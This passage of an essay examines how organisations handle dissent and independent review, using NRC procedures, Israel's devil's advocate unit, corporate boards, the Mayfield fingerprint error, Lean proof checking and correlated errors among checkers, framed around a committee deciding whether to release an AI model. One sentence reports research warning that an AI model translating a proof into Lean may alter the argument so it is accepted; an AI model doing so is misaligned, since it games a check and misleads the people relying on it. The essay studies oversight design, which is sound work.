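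The same plan eliminates appeals. The NRC told Congress that since 2008 staff had filed 63 differing professional opinions and appealed 25 of the decisions, and that only one appeal had changed the outcome. The agency concluded that appeals were not worth the resources. That may be right, but the figures don't prove it. One reversal in 25 could mean that the first decisions were nearly always right, or that senior officials nearly always backed their managers. Managers may also decide more carefully when they know that someone above them could read the file. Twenty-five appeals in about 17 years is roughly three every two years, so catching one serious error could justify all of them. And if the head of the office that wrote the disputed document still makes the first decision, ending appeals makes that decision final.

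NASA's project rules ask managers and technical authorities to resolve a disagreement before acting whenever possible. When the decision is urgent, a project manager may go ahead "at risk" while the dispute continues, provided that the next level of management knows. The dissenter can't stop the work, so this would be a poor compromise for a release committee, because release is usually the risky step. It could make more sense for a limited trial that the committee can stop.

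### What happens to the critic afterwards

All of these agencies forbid reprisals in some form. Under a 1998 version of the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual*, anyone who retaliates against a user of the Dissent Channel or reveals who wrote a message is subject to discipline. At the NRC, employees can ask a manager to file their opinion for them, and managers must not count participation against anyone in a performance review.

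Many people who used the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's dissent procedures thought their managers had punished them for it. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes an agency survey in which three-quarters of respondents reported poor reviews after objecting. Sixty-three per cent felt colleagues had excluded them from work activities, and 25 per cent thought they had lost a promotion. Only 32 per cent thought anyone had fully considered their views before the decision. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and a bad review can have other causes, but the agency's inspector general substantiated several complaints.

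The belief that dissent is dangerous discourages people from speaking up even when it is mistaken. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15 per cent of NRC staff said they would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear regulation and chose the most worrying figures, and some of the other 85 per cent may prefer to talk to their boss. But the NRC took the problem seriously enough to commission a 100-page internal study of reprisals from Renee Pedersen, who had run its dissent programmes for years. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, reads the study as confirming that staff were afraid to speak up.

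An appointed critic has less to fear from objecting, since everyone knows it is the critic's job. The Israeli army has had such critics for half a century.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

In early October 1973, Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young Israeli intelligence officer, wrote two memos arguing that an Egyptian military exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior did not pass them on, and Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, blamed the surprise largely on Military Intelligence's fixed belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft to strike deep inside Israel.

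Military Intelligence then set up a review unit known as *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, described it in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Experienced officers criticised the analysts' work and wrote papers arguing against their conclusions. They also examined sudden changes for the worse that nobody else expected. Their papers went directly to the head of Military Intelligence and the main decision-makers, so no superior could suppress them as Siman-Tov's had suppressed his. Kuperwasser added that the analysts respected these officers.

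The unit was in about as good a position as an official critic can hope for, but Hamas still surprised Israel on 7 October 2023. Israeli press reports after the attack said the unit's head had warned in the preceding weeks that the danger of a conflict was growing. An army can't decide where to put its soldiers from such a general warning. But if the reports are right, the unit objected, its objection reached senior people, and they kept to their view that Hamas did not want a full-scale war. The army's own inquiry, which it summarised in February 2025, found that this view had been wrong for years.

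Sincere dissent failed too. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in the New York Times in November 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst in the army's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary, and she argued back. She was specific and believed what she wrote, so her failure is hard to blame on her playing an assigned role. As far as public accounts show, nobody had to write down why they thought the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities and what evidence would change their mind.

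The Israeli unit also illustrates the problem that colleagues learn to expect a permanent critic's objections. Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 1 per cent, and a review unit issues a warning in 90 per cent of months when an attack is coming and 30 per cent of months when none is. A warning then raises the chance of attack only to about 3 per cent. If the unit warned in just 5 per cent of the months with no attack coming, a warning would raise the chance to about 15 per cent. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the unit's real record.) A commander can reasonably discount the first unit's warnings in general, but he may then ignore a correct one.

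The usual reply is to rotate the role, as Janis recommended. That keeps one person from becoming tiresome, but whoever holds the role must still object every month. Another is to set a higher bar for objecting. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older guide, reserved the procedure for disagreements that have a sound rationale and are important enough for higher management to decide. Someone who would have chosen differently but "can live with it" should not use it. This keeps formal dissent rare and therefore informative, but small doubts, including the engineer's at this stage, may never get a hearing.

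A better reply is to judge the objection by its evidence. How often a unit warns matters a great deal if it offers only a verdict, but much less if its paper describes an exercise that follows a captured plan step by step, because the reader can check the steps directly.

### Company boards

Company law relies mainly on independent directors. The New York Stock Exchange requires a majority of directors at most listed companies to be independent, meaning that they have no material relationship with the company. It also requires directors from outside management to meet regularly without the executives. These rules give boards members who could object, but don't require anyone to do so.

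Directors seldom dissent in meetings. In *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach studied the board minutes of 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Boards disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5 per cent of the issues they discussed, and saw only one option on 99 per cent of issues. But in 63 per cent of meetings they asked for more information, took an initiative of their own, or declined to vote with the chief executive. A sensible chief executive also drops proposals that the board would reject, so those never appear in the minutes. Still, a board that sees only one option is in the same position as the release committee that had a single report.

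China offers better evidence on individual directors, because listed companies there must disclose how independent directors vote. Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna (2016), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left, or in the 60 days before either the chair or the director left. This suggests that who appoints the critic matters even when the critic meets every formal test of independence.

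Researchers disagree about what dissent does to a director's career. Ma and Khanna found that dissenters were more likely to drop out of the market for directorships. Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016), found that the market eventually rewarded dissenters with more board seats, and that regulators were less likely to punish them. Both findings could be true of different directors, since losing one seat does less harm to someone with a strong reputation.

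American law also gives directors a self-interested reason to record their dissent. In Delaware, where many large companies are registered, directors who approve an unlawful dividend can be personally liable for it, but a director who voted against it can avoid liability by having the dissent entered in the minutes. The Model Business Corporation Act, which many other states follow, goes further and treats a director who attends a meeting and stays silent as having agreed. The drawback is that directors can protect themselves by recording a dissent without doing anything to change the decision.

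Boards can also pay for an opposing case. Warren Buffett proposed this for acquisitions in his 2009 letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders. The bankers who advise a board on a purchase often earn much more if it goes through, so he suggested hiring a second adviser who gets paid only if it doesn't. The second adviser would be as biased as the first, but in the other direction, and would have a strong reason to be thorough. The directors would then have to weigh two partisan cases, much as cardinals once did when considering candidates for sainthood. Boards seem to have rarely tried this, so there is little evidence on how well it works.

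Delaware's courts have encouraged a stronger check when a controlling shareholder wants to buy out the other shareholders. In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), the state's supreme court offered such deals more lenient judicial review on several conditions. One was that a committee of independent directors could choose its own advisers and reject the deal. The buyer therefore has to persuade the committee, not just hear its objections.

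### When dissent becomes a ritual

The most serious objection to all these rules is that people learn to comply with them without listening to the dissent. A committee can appoint a devil's advocate, hear her briefly, write "objections considered" in the minutes and vote as it had already planned. It may be worse off than with no rule, because outsiders will take the minutes as a sign that it scrutinized the decision. A chair who has to produce an objection also has good reason to pick a weak one.

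That is a good argument against rules that only require someone to object, but a weaker one against a duty to answer the objection, because other people can check a written answer. If the chair has to write "the model excluded all crashed runs from the pass rate", the engineer can ask for the logs and see whether that is true. Answers can become a ritual too, since a manager can write two pages that avoid the point. It helps if the critic agrees on the question first and someone other than the manager reads the reply.

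Someone outside the organisation may read a dissent much later. In September 2026 Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the congressional panels that fund the NRC, wrote to its chairman about the agency's sweeping revision of its safety rules. They asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion on the changes, along with management's response to each (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

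## What it means for a critic to be independent

Most of these rules ask for somebody independent, but they mean different things by it. The New York Stock Exchange's rule is about a director's ties to the company, NASA's is about who funds the critic, and the NRC's is about who is whose boss. If the chair of the release committee asks for an independent review of the safety report, she could have any of five things in mind:

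- independence of interest: the critic has no stake in the outcome
- independence of appointment: the proposer can neither choose nor dismiss the critic
- independence of information: the critic can get evidence that the proposer did not select
- independence of method: the critic checks the claim in a different way
- independence of error: the critic is no more likely to be wrong where the proposer is wrong

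A critic can fail a committee by missing a flaw or by noticing it and keeping quiet. Independence of interest and of appointment mostly guard against keeping quiet, while independence of information and of method help the critic notice flaws. The committee ultimately wants independence of error, which none of the other four guarantees.

Two checkers are what statisticians call conditionally independent if, given the truth, a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. The definition takes the truth as given because two good reviewers will usually agree simply by both being right, and that shouldn't count against their independence. A committee has to worry about reviewers who tend to be wrong in the same cases.

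### Having one kind without the others

Suppose a professor of computer security with no ties to the company reviews the report without pay. If the staff send her only the report and its table of pass rates, she won't learn that some test runs crashed. One of the engineer's colleagues, who has access to every log, could find the crashed runs in an afternoon, but his pay depends on the company and his manager wants the model released this week.

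The chair might add a second unpaid professor, who studied in the same department as the first and learned to test models from the same textbook. If the textbook doesn't cover crashed runs, both professors may overlook them, even if they never speak to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) note more generally in *Independent Opinions* that opinions can be statistically dependent even when people form them in isolation, because the same evidence or circumstances affected them all.

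A rival developer's model is in much the same position as the second professor. The rival gains nothing from this release and the chair can pick the model herself, but the rival trained it on much of the same text. Warren Buffett's second adviser is the reverse case because he has a large stake in the outcome but is unlikely to miss the flaws the bankers miss.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat show how much it can matter who appoints the critic. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. The researchers then tested a reform for two years in a trial that covered 473 plants, according to the International Initiative for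 Impact Evaluation (3ie). For 233 of them, the new system assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool.

The auditors under the new system reported more truthfully. However, other agencies also re-checked a random sample of their work, and accurate auditors earned a bonus in the second year, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from the change in how auditors were appointed. The failure was also unusually simple, because auditors who repeatedly report figures just under the limit probably know, or could easily find out, that the true figure is higher. Changing who pays them can fix that, but it won't help a critic who honestly overlooks something.

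### Four examiners and one fingerprint

In March 2004 terrorists bombed trains in Madrid, and Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators connected to the attack. Three FBI examiners wrongly concluded that it belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, who spent two weeks in custody.

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) reconstructed how a fourth examiner came to agree with the first three. When Mayfield's lawyers challenged the match, a judge ordered the government to let another expert see the print. Prosecutors offered the lawyers three names, all recommended by the FBI Laboratory, and the lawyers picked Kenneth Moses, a much-honoured veteran of the San Francisco police crime laboratory. He received digital images on 18 May and testified by telephone the next morning that the print was Mayfield's, with 16 matching points. The same day, the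 FBI learned that Spanish police had matched the print to an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud.

In a statement that May, the FBI described the false match as "independently analyzed". It was independent in some senses, since Moses had no obvious stake in the outcome and Mayfield's own lawyers had chosen him, though only from a short list. But he compared the images the FBI supplied, in much the way the FBI's examiners had, and was misled by the same resemblance that had misled three examiners before him. The OIG found that as many as ten details in the two prints corresponded, a degree of similarity it called extraordinarily rare.

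The FBI at first blamed the error on the digital image. The OIG rejected that explanation and doubted that access to the original evidence would necessarily have prevented the error, so independence of information might not have prevented Moses's error either. A critic also doesn't always need a new method. The Spanish police compared fingerprints too, and in April they told the FBI that their comparison with Mayfield was "negative". The FBI's examiners said they were "absolutely confident" before they found out why the Spanish disagreed.

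In May an FBI unit chief flew to Madrid, where Spanish officials were ready to explain how they had identified Daoud. The unit chief declined to discuss it because he had been up all night, knew little of the case, and wanted to remain independent. In giving that last reason, he confused listening to an argument with deferring to its conclusion. A critic who adopts a conclusion because someone else reached it adds nothing to it, but he can listen to the argument and still use his own judgement to test it, and he may learn where to look.

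He had some reason to be careful, because seeing the answer first can distort what an examiner sees. The FBI's examiners had reasoned in a circle, letting clear details in Mayfield's prints lead them to see features in the murky one that were not there. The OIG therefore recommended that examiners write down what they see in an unknown print before comparing it with anybody's. It also wanted better procedures for blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know what the first concluded. Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI’s Progress Responding to the Recommendations from the Mayfield Case* reports that five years later the FBI used blind verification in certain cases, including those that rest on a single identification. A release committee could follow the same order. Its reviewer would count passes and failures in the raw transcripts and write the numbers down before reading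 the report and arguing with the people who wrote it.

### Checking a proof by machine

The clearest recent example of a different method comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs, without a readable paper. Both he and Anthropic had a lot to gain if people accepted the proof.

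A human referee often passes quickly over steps in a proof that look routine. In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects the proof if any step fails, regardless of how confident the style is or how famous the author is.

The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that he had proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. They checked an inert export, so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

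In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes another check he ran at the University of Waterloo with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof. Claude was not independent, so it would have been a poor choice as a referee giving its opinion. But the method was independent, because the verdict came from Lean's kernel and a second, independently written one, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the work.

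Using several proof checkers relies on their errors being independent. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that a bug in one would "hopefully" not be in another. This worked well for years, but in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people found a spate of them in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

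Even with a perfect checker, people must still decide whether the formal statement means what they think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. He also reports that OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and that the code for about 38 of them did not even state the paper's main theorem. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn that an AI model translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument to get it accepted, in which case the check does not show whether the written proof is correct.

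Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a Lean-checked result without studying it is still basically an appeal to authority. That is true, but outsiders can rerun a Lean check themselves, and few authorities allow that with their work. The practical obstacle is computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he had to compile the code on one that Anthropic provided.

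Nobody knows how to state "this model is safe to release" in Lean, but some claims in a safety report can be checked in a similar way. A second team could write its own script to recount the passes from the raw logs, and if the two counts differ, at least one is wrong. The team would still have to define a pass correctly, for example by not counting a crashed run as one, just as mathematicians have to state the right theorem.

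### Why an objection can be worth more than an approval

On the day Alpöge announced his result, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the Riemann Hypothesis, written without AI (Vakil, 2026, *Hurried Announcement*). Vakil wrote that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been looking closely at the draft for months and that it was "so far looking good". Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. Masullo himself considers the draft far from ready, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

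Conrad's months of reading were good evidence, and Vakil presented his approval as provisional. A single specific problem can still outweigh that evidence, because other mathematicians can check whether the step fails. It doesn't matter whether a professor, a stranger or an AI model found it. When a reader reports finding no errors, others have no specific step to check, so they can only judge how likely that reader was to notice an error if there was one.

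This asymmetry holds for any critic. An objection that others can verify is valuable whatever its source, while silence or approval is worth only as much as the critic's chance of catching what the proposer missed. Suppose the chair thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the report contains a fatal flaw its authors missed. Let *c* be the chance that the critic would catch such a flaw, and suppose the critic never objects to a sound report. If the critic approves, the chance that a flaw remains is

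0.2(1 − *c*) / [0.2(1 − *c*) + 0.8].

Approval cuts the risk from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent if *c* is 90 per cent, but only to about 18 per cent if *c* is 10 per cent.

The right value for *c* is the critic's catch rate on the flaws that the authors missed, which can be much lower than her rate on all flaws. If draft reports contain 100 fatal flaws, the authors might find and fix 80. A critic who saw the drafts before those fixes would catch the same 80 and 4 of the other 20, so she could truthfully say that she catches 84 per cent of flaws. A chair who used that figure would think that her approval cuts the risk to about 4 per cent. But she catches only 4 of the 20 flaws that remain after the fixes, so her approval leaves the risk at about 17 per cent. The more closely the critic's mistakes match the authors', the lower *c* will be.

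Philosophers reached a similar conclusion by asking how a layperson should weigh agreement among experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considered a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A follower's agreement adds no evidence that the guru is right, because the follower would agree even if the guru were wrong. On Goldman's account, a second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

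Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that opinions do not always lose their weight when they are not independent. If followers chose their guru carefully, for instance, the fact that so many trust him is some evidence that he is reliable. This is a fair correction, but it does little to reassure the chair, because the followers' care is evidence about the guru's general record, and they have still not looked for flaws in his latest claim.

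Zach Barnett proposes a more practical test, which is whether one should have expected the experts to agree. If anyone could have predicted their agreement with certainty, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one expert's opinion. Before the chair consults a second AI model, she could write down how likely the model is to approve the report even if the report is badly wrong. If her answer is "almost certain", she can skip the consultation unless she rewords the request.

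### Objections that nobody can check in time

When nobody can verify an objection before the deadline, the chair has only the critic's word for it, so the source matters again. Suppose the engineer brings up the crashed runs on the evening of the vote, and retrieving the logs will take three days. As with the Israeli unit's warnings, how much his objection should change the chair's estimate depends on how often he objects to sound reports. If he objects to sound reports as often as to flawed ones, she should still put the chance of a fatal flaw at 20 per cent.

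Even then, she has learned which logs to open, and she could not have learned that from an approval. She can compare the harm of a three-day delay with the harm of releasing a flawed model. If the release would be a hundred times worse than the delay, waiting is the better choice whenever checking the logs has more than a 1 per cent chance of revealing a fatal flaw in time.

That seems to give everyone a veto, since almost any objection meets a threshold of 1 per cent. A committee can limit the damage by granting a delay only for a named check with a fixed end date. It should also ask for the critic's reasons immediately. The FBI had about a month between the Spanish "negative" and Daoud's identification, and could have used it to find out exactly where the Spanish thought the prints differed.

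The committee cannot verify some objections before release. If a critic predicts that attackers will be more inventive than the company's testers, for example, the committee has no record to check. It has to judge the prediction by the critic's experience and reasoning, and on those grounds an objection is not inherently more credible than an approval.

### False alarms and minor flaws

Checking objections takes time, and a false one can take as long to check as a true one. Suppose a critic sends the committee 40 objections, only one of them sound, and each takes an hour to check. With 20 hours left before the vote, and no way to tell which objections are more likely to be sound, the committee has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the sound one. If the critic had sent only five objections, including the sound one, the committee could have checked them all. It is therefore sensible to consider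 the source of an objection when deciding what to check first, although the source is irrelevant once someone has verified the objection. A critic can also make checking faster by citing the page, log file or line of code.

A critic who raises minor flaws but misses the fatal one is a different problem, because all her objections are correct. Moses did something a little like this. He called the identification "quite difficult", pointed out distortion in the print, and said he would have liked to see the original evidence, but he still confirmed the match. Such caveats make a reviewer sound thorough, and a committee that has just corrected a dozen small mistakes may become more confident in its report.

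The critic's corrections do improve the report, but her silence about a kind of flaw is reassuring only to the extent that she was likely to catch it. A critic who spots every mislabelled chart reads closely, but she might still not notice that runs are missing from the charts. It also isn't always obvious which flaws are minor. According to Buzzard, a sign error led to the retraction of three of the papers that OpenAI had released without Lean code.

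A committee can estimate a critic's catch rate by testing the critic on cases where the answer is known. After the Mayfield case, the FBI Laboratory announced that it would mix decoys, pairs of prints that do not match, into its blind verifications. The chair could plant a few serious flaws in a copy of the safety report, for instance by deleting a batch of failed tests, and count how many the critic finds. If the critic misses most of them, the chair should give its approval little weight. A high score is harder to interpret, because the staff can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, and they are least likely to have missed those kinds in the report itself.

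## How shared errors weaken a second check

The usual argument for asking several people goes back to a voting theorem published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, states that if each voter is right more often than not and all vote independently, the majority's accuracy rises towards certainty as the panel grows. If three independent voters are each right 70 per cent of the time, all three are right 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. For the same reason, the release committee's secret ballot did better with twenty-five members than with nine.

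Multiplying the chances like this is correct only if the voters' errors are independent. If all three rely on the same summary of the evidence and always reach the same answer, the panel is right 70 per cent of the time, no more often than a single voter. The theorem also implies that when each voter is wrong more often than right, a larger independent panel becomes more and more certain to be wrong.

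### Flaws that two checkers both miss

Suppose the chair sends the safety report to an auditor and a professor, and will release the model only if both approve. She has to worry about false agreement, in which both approve a report that has a fatal flaw. Let *p*₁ be the share of flawed reports that the auditor approves and *p*₂ the share that the professor approves. If their errors are independent, they both approve *p*₁*p*₂ of the flawed reports. In general they both approve

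*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where *r* is the correlation between their errors on flawed reports.

The formula follows from giving each checker a score of 1 for missing a flaw and 0 for catching it. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both checkers miss the flaw, so its average is the share of flaws that both miss. The covariance of the scores is that share minus *p*₁*p*₂, and the correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √[*p*(1 − *p*)]. Rearranging gives the formula.

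*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study AI models that check the same claims. It also gives the upper limit on false agreement, which is the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂, because two checkers can't both miss more flaws than the better one misses alone.

If the auditor misses 10 per cent of flaws and the professor misses 5 per cent, they would both miss 0.5 per cent if their errors were independent. The square root is about 0.065, so a correlation of 0.3 adds about 2 percentage points, raising the share they both miss to about 2.5 per cent.

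| Overlap in their errors | Flaws that both miss | Professor's misses that the auditor catches | Chance of a flaw after two approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*r* = 0) | 0.5% | 90% | 0.12% |
| Some (*r* = 0.3) | 2.5% | 51% | 0.6% |
| As much as possible (*r* ≈ 0.69) | 5% | 0% | 1.2% |

The last column assumes that 20 per cent of reports are flawed and that both checkers always approve sound ones. Out of 10,000 reports, 8,000 are sound and get two approvals. Of the 2,000 flawed ones, 10 get two approvals if the errors are independent, about 49 if the correlation is 0.3, and 100 at the limit. Flawed reports therefore make up 0.12, 0.6 and 1.2 per cent of those with two approvals. The professor alone would also approve 100 flawed reports, so at the limit the chair learns nothing more from the auditor's approval.

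In this example, even a correlation of 0.3 makes false agreement almost five times as common as it would be if the errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of about that size between AI models. The correlation can't reach 1 here, because two people with different miss rates can't miss exactly the same flaws. At 0.69, the auditor catches none of the professor's misses, though a reader might take that figure to mean he still catches some.

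Correlated errors do proportionally more damage when the checkers are good. Two checkers who each miss 40 per cent of flaws would both miss 16 per cent if their errors were independent, and 23 per cent if the errors had a correlation of 0.3. If each missed only 1 per cent, the same correlation would raise the share they both miss from 0.01 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, a thirtyfold increase. A chair who multiplies the two miss rates therefore underestimates the joint miss rate by the largest factor when the reviewers are most reliable.

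### How many votes a panel is worth

For larger panels, a simple formula gives the effective number of votes, meaning the number of independent voters who would carry as much information. If a panel has *k* members and the errors of each pair correlate at *r*, it is worth

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

votes. The formula comes from asking how much the share of correct votes varies by chance. If *v* is the variance of a single vote, the share of correct votes among *n* independent voters has variance *v*/*n*. With correlation, the variance for *k* voters is *v*[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of votes.

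At a correlation of 0.3, nine voters are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and twenty-five are equivalent to 3.0. As the panel grows, the number approaches a limit of 1/*r*, which is 3.3 here. Adding members averages out their individual mistakes but not the ones they share. Kohli used this formula to estimate that a panel of nine AI models was equivalent to about two independent votes.

The formula assumes that every pair is equally correlated, and it measures how steady the panel's average is rather than how often its majority is right. Two panels each worth 2.6 votes can have different error rates, depending on whether the errors are spread over many cases or concentrated in a few where most of the panel fails.

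### Why checkers who never talk make the same mistakes

Engineers ran into shared errors when they tried to make software safe enough for aircraft and nuclear plants. In a technique called N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the output that the majority agree on. Engineers hoped that the versions would fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why they generally will not, even if the teams never communicate.

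Their explanation is that some cases are harder than others for everybody. Suppose 90 per cent of fatal flaws in safety reports are easy, and any competent reviewer misses 5 per cent of them. The other 10 per cent are hard, and a reviewer misses 55 per cent of those. Each reviewer then misses 10 per cent of all flaws. Suppose also that two reviewers work separately, and that whether one misses a particular flaw doesn't change the other's chance of missing it. They both miss 0.25 per cent of the easy flaws and about 30 per cent of the hard ones, or 3.25 per cent of all flaws. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give 1 per cent. Their errors correlate at 0.25 even though neither influenced the other.

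This happens because a flaw that one reviewer misses is more likely to be hard. Of the flaws one reviewer misses, 55 per cent are hard, so the other reviewer's chance of missing a flaw the first one missed is 32.5 per cent rather than 10 per cent.

Eckhardt and Lee define the difficulty of an input as the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on it. They prove that the chance of two programs failing together is the square of the average difficulty plus its variance across inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which they thought unlikely in most applications. Keeping reviewers apart can therefore make their errors independent on each particular flaw, but not across all the flaws a report might contain.

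They also worked through a distribution of difficulty they considered reasonable, in which an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Keeping failures below one in a billion would take a majority vote among seventeen versions. Engineers who assumed that the versions failed independently would think five were enough.

Hard cases can even make a larger panel worse. In the reviewing example, most reviewers miss a hard flaw, so by Condorcet's theorem, adding reviewers makes the majority more likely to miss it. A panel of nine that decides by majority misses about 6 per cent of all flaws. A very large panel misses nearly every hard flaw, and its overall miss rate rises back towards the 10 per cent of a single reviewer. If the committee instead investigates whenever any of the nine objects, only about 0.05 per cent of flaws get past all of them. The committee would have more false alarms to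 check, but investigating every objection is far better than deciding by majority if the reviewers really are independent on each flaw.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs that teams write by different methods. What is hard under one method may be easy under another, so the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's result becomes the covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative.

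Suppose half of all fatal flaws are in the data and half in the reasoning. Someone who reads the report misses 18 per cent of the data flaws and 2 per cent of the reasoning flaws, while someone who recounts the logs misses 2 per cent of the data flaws and 18 per cent of the reasoning flaws. Each misses 10 per cent overall. If their errors were independent, two checkers would both miss 1 per cent of flaws. Two readers would both miss 1.64 per cent, but a reader and a recounter would both miss only 0.36 per cent.

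In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) doubted that anyone could yet justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. But they thought that different methods would always produce somewhat different difficulties, so two equally reliable methods should on average do better than one method used twice. Littlewood reached a similar result outside software in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, by generalising a model of hardware.

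### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known experiment on this question was reported in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

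Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the shared faults were gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student handled only one of these cases. A shared classroom is unlikely to explain such faults, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming also made several of the shared mistakes, as one would expect if some parts of the problem were hard for everybody.

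Voting still helped a lot. The average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed about 40 times. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed about once. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had done much to develop it, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avizienis thought the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" rather than proper N-version programming. The critics also complained that the problem was small, the programs were coursework, and 200 acceptance tests were too few.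 In a UCLA experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was a mistake, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They said that the UCLA team had not reported how often its programs failed together, and that their own programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, in which researchers again rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. The NASA-led team included one of the critics and used a method close to UCLA's.

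The NASA result seems to me decisive on the narrow question, because the critics' main explanation was that a better process would have given a different answer. Careful development may still remove many faults, as they argued, but that does not necessarily make the remaining faults independent. It may leave a larger proportion of shared faults if those are harder to find. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for the one problem they studied.

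Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) followed up the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the same specification to AI models and testing 48 of the resulting programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures by two-thirds. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written programs on 224 other problems and found that voting gained less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent.

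### When a more diverse checker is the worse choice

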